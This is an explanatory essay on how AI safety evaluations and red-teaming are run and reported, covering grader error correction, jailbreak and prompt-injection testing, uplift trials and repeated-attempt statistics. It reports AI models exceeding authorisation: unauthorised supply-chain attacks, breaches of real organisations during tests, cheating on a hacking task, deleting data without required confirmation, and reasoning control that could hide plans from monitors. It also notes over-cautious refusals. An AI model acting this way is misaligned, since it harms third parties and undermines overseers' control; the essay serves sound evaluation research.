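Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They have people label a sample of answers to estimate the grader's error rates, then calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the sample and the main test. They show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the grader in the example, the measured rate is too high when fewer than one answer in six is harmful, and too low when more are.

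The correction needs very precise error rates when failures are rare. If the false-alarm rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the same measured rate of 2.88% would imply a true failure rate of 1.56%, and at 2.5% it would imply 0.43%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 good answers labelled by people. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a ten-point confidence interval, which is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 1%.

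*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction formula can greatly amplify bias if the grader is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. The same can happen when testers measure the grader's errors on one model and use them to correct another model's score.

A very high score limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised, but not how many harmful answers it can have missed. For example, Astra scored 99.8% on OpenAI's severe biology prompts, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged anything close to 2% of the good answers.

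### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates between systems are unsound. Their first condition for a sound comparison, "conceptual coherence", is that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. In a medical trial, for example, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Their second condition, "measurement validity", is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

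Researchers often break the first condition by counting attempts differently. One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack generated 392 answers to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the older attack generated only one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore can't show which attack is better. An attack success rate often measures the share of harmful goals reached, regardless of how many attempts that took.

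Results can be invalid even when attempts are counted fairly. Some supposedly harmful prompts are harmless, such as a request for tips on using dating apps. The grader may also make different mistakes on different models. In a constructed example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. For system A, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones. For system B, it flags 90% and 30%. The measured attack success rate is therefore 46% for system A and 60% for system B, although the two are equally safe.

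Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system, and note that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

Their argument applies to rates. When red-teamers are trying to discover whether a dangerous failure is possible at all, one confirmed example is enough.

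A comparison within one card usually meets the first condition if the developer gives each model the same prompts and the same number of attempts. Grading errors that differ by model are harder to rule out. A model trained on safe completions probably gives more partial answers than an older model that refuses, and partial answers are harder to grade.

### Why refusals count as successes in capability tests

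A refusal counts as a pass in a test of harmful requests, but ordinary marking would count it as a wrong answer in a capability test. A knowledgeable model that refused often would therefore score as if it lacked the knowledge.

To account for refusals, OpenAI publishes two scores for some of Astra's biology tests. The raw score counts refusals as wrong. The adjusted score makes the worst-case assumption and counts them as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model could have scored if it had not refused.

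On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's raw score was 63.33% and its adjusted score was 90.00%. OpenAI's warning threshold, based on the most common answers from experts, was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how refusals were graded. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete safe answers, which the adjusted score counts as correct. Astra therefore got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%. If the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, its true score would also be above the threshold.

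The adjustment complicates comparisons with older models because Astra refused more often than they did on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than greater ability. The adjustment corrects for refusals, but the adjusted score still isn't an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a better prompt or more time might turn some wrong answers into right ones.

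For the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI also tests a helpful-only version of the model. This removes most of the problem, but the two versions may differ in skill. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

### Why scores from earlier cards don't carry over

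OpenAI generally advises against comparing scores between cards because its policies, graders and data change. Each of these changes can alter a score even if the model stays the same.

A change of policy can turn a failure into a pass. Under OpenAI's older rules on crime, a model was supposed to refuse requests that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing, so the overview of car theft that passes now would probably have failed. A better grader can also make a model look safer. If the grader in the worked example cut its false alarms from 2% to 1%, the measured failure rate would fall from 2.88% to 1.89%, and the model would appear a third safer. New data can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the new prompts are harder.

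OpenAI prints results for older models beside Astra's, though it notes that these may differ slightly from the figures it published when those models launched.

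## How human red-teaming is run and written up

Human red-teamers write their prompts as they test, but the developer chooses the risks to investigate, recruits the testers, writes their instructions and decides which version of the model they can attack. These choices affect what the testers find, and the model card usually includes only a small part of the record of the testing.

### An early campaign with crowd workers

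*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes one of the first large campaigns, which is also one of the best documented. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Before each conversation, the worker described their planned attack on the model in a sentence or two. At every turn the model gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one and continued from there. At the end, they rated the attack's success on a five-point scale.

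*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes a campaign in which crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them, so the results mostly reflect what a small group thought to try. When other workers reviewed a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about whether the attack had worked.

Ganguli and colleagues used the attacks to compare models of three sizes and four types. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. The most resistant type generated several answers and showed the worker only the least harmful ones, but it often resisted attacks by giving evasive answers.

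### Choosing the risks and the testers

OpenAI has relied more on invited experts. In its paper on external red-teaming, it dates the practice to its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and recommends choosing testers to suit the risks. It picks those risks partly by asking specialists. To prepare for models more dangerous than Astra, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, who discussed which steps would be hardest for someone trying to cause severe biological harm. It also writes private scenarios about particular kinds of attacker and shows them to a few trusted outsiders for comment.

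A campaign planned this way will mostly test for harms that the specialists already expect. More open-ended testing can find others. For example, outsiders whom OpenAI let test the voice features of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found that it sometimes began imitating the user's voice.

The right testers depend on what is being tested. A virologist can tell whether an answer about a virus is correct, but may have little practice getting around a model's refusals. Crowd workers can produce thousands of conversations, but often can't check technical answers. Staff know the developer's policies well, but may share its blind spots. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. That range helps testers find harms that depend on language or local knowledge, which a small team in California could easily miss.

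Developers also run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who find a flaw. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a Claude model guarded by classifiers, and none found a method that worked on most of the target questions. But that version also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

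Because a bounty pays only for success, it can attract skilled people whom the developer would not have thought to hire. It also gives participants a reason to stop early if the target looks hard, so the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of effort.

### Access and time

A developer can give testers an early version of the model, while there is still time to change it, or a late one that resembles what customers will use. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), ten people tested early versions in single exchanges, and 30 then tested versions with some protections. In the last two phases, 65 people tested near-final versions, eventually through the phone app that ordinary users would have. A failure found in the first phase might no longer exist at release, so readers need to know which version the testers used.

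Testers can have more information than a real attacker. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms and told them which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. An ordinary user would see only that the request had failed. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the private policies that the safeguards enforce.

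OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute similar help for a test of OpenAI's biological safeguards. It provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack others separately. This saves time because testers can look for the weakest part directly. But it also makes a successful attack harder to interpret, because someone without the same access might have taken much longer to find it or never found it.

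### How instructions affect the findings

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works on red-teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated methods. It sorts the differences between the exercises into thirteen dimensions, including instruction length, tester expertise and time allowed, which ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Anthropic's 2022 campaign had one of the most open-ended briefs, to "make the AI behave badly". Other briefs named a risk, divided it into categories and gave criteria for each. Instructions for people usually start with an objective, may suggest lines of attack and often list forbidden actions. Instructions for automated attackers more often assign a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and tell the model to ignore ethical limits.

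To test whether these differences matter, the group took instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan (a security company), the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST (a Korean university). A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The most general versions named only the kind of harm, the next level added a subtype, and the most detailed added a specific harm.

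The same model then acted as the attacker, writing 100 prompts for each version, improving them with a standard automated method and using them on five target models. After the group discarded faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
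|---|---|
| Risk named in general terms | 18.3% |
| Subtype of the risk named | 16.1% |
| Specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

More detailed instructions raised the attack success rate only for psychological harm, where it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% when the instructions named a specific harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, each extra level of detail lowered the rate. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm leads the attacker to ask for something the target model has strong safeguards against. On GLM-5.2, the largest open model in the experiment, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and about 5% with more detailed ones.

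These effects are fairly small. In the group's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a starting rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm mattered almost as much as the target model, but all the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

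The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the rest. Some of the five original sets had examples and others didn't, and the rewriting didn't change that, so something else about the sets with examples could explain their higher success rate. The attackers were also language models, which may follow instructions more literally than people do. The main patterns held when the group repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as attacker, but a trial with human red-teamers would be much better evidence about human campaigns.

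Even without the simulations, the review suggests that if testers are told to check whether a model will help with cyberattacks, a lack of reported problems with eating disorders is very weak evidence that there are none. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their instructions or, where the wording could help attackers, to describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

### From a finding to a sentence in the card

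A finding is useful to the developer only if its staff can reproduce it. OpenAI asked the four firms that tested Astra to submit the full record of each attack. It then checked whether the jailbreak produced help that its policies forbid. If so, it also checked whether the model still worked well, because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. For hacking, OpenAI tested this by running the jailbroken model on a set of software-attack problems.

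None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Some attacks may still have got forbidden answers, since the criteria could exclude a jailbreak whose answers were of poor quality. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, probably in part because the attackers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies.

After a campaign, the developer decides what to fix. In its paper on external red-teaming, OpenAI describes sorting the findings by policy, writing new policy where none applies, and turning good examples into automated tests it can rerun on later models. It may also retrain the model or adjust a classifier. The best evidence that a fix works comes from having the original testers attack again, since they know how to vary the attack.

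People also have to read what the testers produce. Feffer and colleagues reviewed a sample of their results by hand and found descriptions of murder, abuse and self-harm. Automation reduces this work, but someone still has to check the serious cases.

A typical card includes very little of this. OpenAI's account of the four firms is a few paragraphs long, mostly about the method, and gives the result in one sentence. It omits the firms' names, how many people took part, how long they worked and how many attacks they tried. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that system cards offer only "terse" summaries of red-teaming, with too little detail for anyone to repeat the work.

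### Expert red-teaming and uplift trials

When a model gives dangerous-sounding answers about chemical or biological weapons, its developer needs to know whether they are correct and would help someone make such a weapon. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model about stages of a harmful project and judge its answers. Google, for example, asked experts to assess how accurately two Gemini systems answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

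Expert judgment can correct an automated score. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested Astra's refusals, also measured its abilities. On one test, the helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both criteria. But SecureBio's experts raised doubts about whether the method in the answer would work efficiently and reliably, so the method's practical value is uncertain.

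Experts can disagree, and their opinion of an answer doesn't show what a less knowledgeable person could do with it. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually ends once the model has produced something harmful, and rarely measures what the same person could have achieved with a search engine. They recommend uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task.

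In their view, such a trial needs at least three conditions. One group does a task with ordinary tools such as web search, another does it with the model's help, and the model attempts it alone. The third condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so the tasks must be safe substitutes, and researchers must show that performance on the substitute task predicts performance on the real one.

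Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

In Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), people who had only the internet scored an average of 25% on a written planning task, compared with 63% for people who also had Claude Opus 4. The uplift, which is the ratio of the two scores, was about 2.5. This ratio depends heavily on the first group's score. If that group scores 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, even if everyone with the model gets full marks. It would then be impossible to observe a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the smallest effect a trial should detect.

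Small trials can also miss real effects. In 2024 OpenAI had 100 biology experts and students answer planning questions with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with the model for experts and 0.25 higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that such a result is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to rule out a dangerous effect. They would accept more false alarms than most researchers do, because overlooking a dangerous model is the worse mistake.

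Written plans may overstate the danger, since laboratory work requires practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models tested are also more than a year old now. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, but it says further laboratory trials could change that decision.

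Uplift trials take months, while developers release models every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. This would save time, but there may be too few good trials so far for reliable predictions.

### Outside testers and what they found

Anthropic says it ran most of the tests in the Opus 5 card in-house. Outside groups played a limited part, mainly in cybersecurity. OpenAI's recent models offer more material for comparing a developer's account with an outsider's account.

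The clearest failure was in GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released earlier in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's protections against misuse for hacking and found a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts through tools. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the institute's experts took six hours to develop it.

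OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version stopped the attack, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Six hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a well-resourced criminal group, though we can't infer from that figure how long someone with ordinary access would have needed.

For Astra, the institute instead examined whether people could still monitor the model by reading its chain of thought. It told the model to follow a rule about how to write its reasoning. A model that can do this might also be able to hide a harmful plan from its monitors. The institute reported that Astra followed the rule in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own figures for the same ability are 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

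The two sets of figures can be partly reconciled. OpenAI's cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and both testers found that models lose control as their reasoning gets longer. The institute's samples may have been shorter on average, or its rules easier. Both results show a large increase from one model to the next. The institute added that it had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra acting through tools, and had not checked whether Astra would actually evade a monitor.

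A later result is harder to reconcile with the card. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

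OpenAI described Astra in its card as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model working on a very difficult hacking problem could cheat by attacking a planted target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

Skill may be part of the explanation. The institute's percentage counts completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so it might succeed where GPT-5.6 Sol tried and failed. The settings also differed, and OpenAI had warned that its test covered only two planted targets and gave limited evidence about other tasks. Even so, the institute's result is good evidence that Astra's restraint in OpenAI's test didn't carry over to every situation.

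Other outside tests measured only what Astra could do. Irregular, a security company, gave it 226 problems involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms that neither model solved any of the hardest problems and adds that nobody had planted the flaws for the models to find. Outside testers depend on the developer for access, and Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed.

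### Test incidents and the interruption of outside testing

External tests of a model's hacking ability can cause harm if the model gets out of its test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

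The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

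These incidents create a trade-off in outside testing. Testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, which makes an escape more dangerous. But if outside testing stops, the developer's results become the main evidence about a new model's hacking ability.

### The charge of "security theater"

Some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves the trust companies and governments place in it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared industry exercises with the research literature and found little agreement about the purpose of red-teaming, who should do it or what should happen to the findings. They think red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

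Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that developers use red-teaming to make their safety claims acceptable to the public, although the method can't support those claims. Even a simple program can have too many possible paths for anyone to test them all, and a language model accepts far more varied inputs. Testers can therefore sample its behaviour but can't guarantee it.

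Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its findings lead to changes. Spelda and Stritecky themselves describe a cycle in which developers retrain a model on the prompts that red-teamers found. In Anthropic's 2022 campaign, workers' choices between two answers showed which was more harmful, and these choices also served as training data. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks it found in Astra before release. These changes don't guarantee safety, but a safeguard can be worth having even if it only makes attacks slower and more expensive.

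The charge is therefore strongest when a company mentions red-teaming without explaining what the testers attacked or what the company changed as a result. It is weaker for GPT-5.5's test, in which an outside body found a serious failure, published it and prompted OpenAI to update its safeguards. But the public has no independent confirmation that the update worked.

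## Automated attackers, repeated attempts and tests of agents

Human red-teaming is slow to organise and produces too few examples to train a model on. Developers therefore use other models for much of the search for failures, since these can make hundreds of attempts on the same target. With that many attempts, the average failure rate is not enough to judge a model. If a model resists 99% of attempts, most persistent attackers may eventually succeed, or very few may, depending on how its failures are spread.

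### How an automated attacker works

Most automated attackers work in a loop. Testers give an attacking model a goal and tell it what it may control. It writes an attempt, the model under test responds, and a grader scores the response. The attacker reads the response and the score, changes its approach and tries again until it succeeds or reaches its limit on attempts. Anthropic's cyber test of Opus 5 works this way, with a limit of 400 calls.

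In a simpler method, called best-of-N sampling, the attacker writes many separate attempts instead of revising earlier ones, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the same number of queries to the target. The attacker that built on its earlier tries succeeded in more test cases, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased. A success rate "within 100 attempts" is therefore hard to interpret unless the card also states whether the attacker could learn from its failures.

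GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI keeps for internal use, specialises in prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of a similar approach on its browser agent. GPT-Red saves a draft attack to a file and submits it to the target. It receives a record of what the target did, feedback from grader models and often the probabilities the target gave to each piece of text. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely get this much information.

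OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. In each round, the training software picks a task that a defender is working on and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or one search result. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, practises against the defender and submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its original task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could learn to resist attacks by doing nothing. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks.

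OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the system with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Its special training probably accounts for only part of this gap. In the same setting, Wallace and colleagues found that the ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote one attack without practice, and did considerably better when it could query the target. They also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The comparison couldn't measure this because the scenarios were chosen beforehand.

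A test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office gives some evidence that GPT-Red's attacks work outside a simulation. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that develop over several exchanges and is limited in attacks that hide instructions in images. A model's resistance to GPT-Red is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in a long conversation with a manipulative user.

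Human testers can succeed where an automated attacker fails. Anthropic supplied example hacking tasks for testing Opus 5's safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none. Trajectory Labs' human testers completed one by tailoring their prompts to it, but Anthropic doesn't expect their method to work on many other tasks.

### Attacks that develop over a conversation

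OpenAI tested Astra against multi-turn jailbreaks using adaptive attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises. It had not used these attackers in Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use. It ran the test without production safeguards.

When an attacker has a budget of n attempts, Astra succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the success rate against the budget, and Astra did better than earlier models. The curve is more informative than a single percentage because it shows how quickly a model's resistance declines as the attacker keeps trying.

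Like its election test, Anthropic's other multi-turn tests use Claude Opus 4.6 to play the user and run without production safeguards. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rubric, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects.

On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 did much worse in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts. On the API, it gave a harmless response to 99.28% of single prompts that suggested a risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of conversations, with a margin of error of nine points. On claude.ai, the figures were 100% and 90%.

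Some of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If each conversation had ten replies, each as safe as a reply to a single prompt, the chance that all ten were safe would be 0.9928^10, or about 93%. The actual figure of 69% suggests that the conversations were also harder than the single prompts, or that the model's answers got worse as the conversations went on. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different grading rules.

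Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI scores its simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm by the share of the model's individual messages that comply with its policies. If 97% of messages complied and failures were independent, only 74% of ten-reply conversations would be free of violations. The same behaviour can therefore look considerably better in an OpenAI card than in an Anthropic one.

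### The automated behavioural audit

Multi-turn tests usually target a particular harm. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit covers a much wider range of conduct, including what the model does when nobody asks for anything harmful. Anthropic tests each model on about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and runs each one twice, for a total of about 3,200 sessions.

In each session, an investigator model explores the scenario with the tested model. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, or connect the tested model to a real computer in an isolated environment. It can also rewind a conversation and try another direction, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. For Opus 5, the investigators were a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model. Mythos 5 then judged every transcript on several dozen traits, such as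 cooperation with misuse, deception of users and reckless use of tools. Anthropic also made the investigators and the judge, so they may share some of the tested model's blind spots.

The scores have little meaning on their own. The judge rates even a conversation about personal finance for weapons assistance and political propaganda, as well as for more relevant traits, so an average score depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. By these scores, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the audit.

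In one transcript, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It reasoned that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted 120 jobs without asking. A grader looking only for harmful text would probably have missed this mistake.

Anthropic repeated the audit with its safeguards switched on. These can transfer a suspicious conversation to the older Opus 4.8. The combined system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several traits because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic still believes the combined system is safer, since Opus 4.8 would be less useful to someone with harmful aims. Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the card's alignment section and pointed out that the audit hardly covered models directing other AI agents. Anthropic plans to add such scenarios.

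Outsiders can run a similar audit with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri also uses one model to explore scenarios and another to judge the transcripts. Because outsiders can write their own scenarios, they depend less on the developer's idea of what might go wrong.

### What repeated attempts do to a failure rate

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate if each attempt has the same chance p of success and the result of one doesn't affect the next. The model resists one attempt with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and k with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure in k attempts is therefore:

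1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of making the model fail, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and more than 99% in 500. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% helps, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

The formula applies to a single prompt. A card usually reports an average over many prompts, and the same average can lead to very different results:

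| How failures are spread (average rate 1% in every case) | Prompts broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 63% |
| One prompt in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% |

In the second case, 100 attempts will almost certainly break each weak prompt, since 1 − 0.9^100 is more than 99.99%, but they can't break the other nine-tenths of the prompts. For any given average, the share of broken prompts is largest when every prompt is equally likely to break, so putting a card's average into the formula gives an upper limit on that share. The limit applies only if the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each try may exceed it.

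The right defense also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. Limiting repeated attempts and banning persistent attackers will help a great deal if every prompt fails occasionally. But if a few prompts fail often, an attacker who finds one needs only a few tries, so fixing those weaknesses matters more.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread to predict results for budgets too large to test. They assume that success rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts that an attacker breaks is then approximately:

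1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. The smaller α is, the more prompts have success rates close to zero, and the more slowly extra attempts break the remaining prompts.

In one simulation, the group sets α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% for a single attempt. If every prompt had that rate, 100 attempts would break nearly all of them. In the simulation, where the rate varies between prompts, about 26% would remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 11% after 1,000.

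Feng and colleagues tested their method on real attacks by making 100 attempts per prompt and predicting the result for 1,000. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore not hold for an attacker who has time to keep trying.

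Testers can also require every repeated attempt to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this rule with the usual one, under which one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. The usual rule suits someone who needs a dangerous answer once, while the stricter rule measures whether an attack is reliable, which matters to someone who wants to use it repeatedly.

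Grading errors accumulate with repetition too. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, a model that never fails has a 39% chance of being marked as failing at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI pointed out in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant that a high attacker budget tests the grader as well as the model.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the choice of grader can change the measured success rate. It tested sending the same harmful requests repeatedly without changing a word. A check that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a model grader with stricter criteria gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave about 42%. Repetition alone did seem to produce real failures, but the refusal-phrase check counted more than twice as many as the manual review.

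### Grading what an agent does

An agent can cause harm directly, because it can send an email or delete a file without waiting for a person to act on its advice. Graders therefore have to examine its actions as well as its words. Actions are sometimes easier to grade than text, since a program can check whether a file was deleted or whether private data reached an outside address.

Some agent tests still measure only whether the model refuses. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Opus 5 without safeguards refused in 89.00% of 610 runs, which means it failed to refuse in about 67. The refusal rate doesn't measure how often the resulting code would have worked, so it is a poor guide to how much harm the model could have done.

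Anthropic also gave its models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer by clicking through programs or typing commands. The tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Without safeguards, Opus 5 refused 93.75%, compared with 84.68% for Sonnet 5 and 81.70% for Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement over Opus 4.8 came from tasks that involved gathering information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Anthropic did not publish how often the models refused harmless tasks in this test, so part of the gain could come from greater caution in general.

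OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces where the danger came from ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, and OpenAI measured how often the agent caused an unintended harmful outcome. The table shows results for the model alone and with a confirmation policy, which is the deployed agent's instructions on when to ask the user before acting.

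| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
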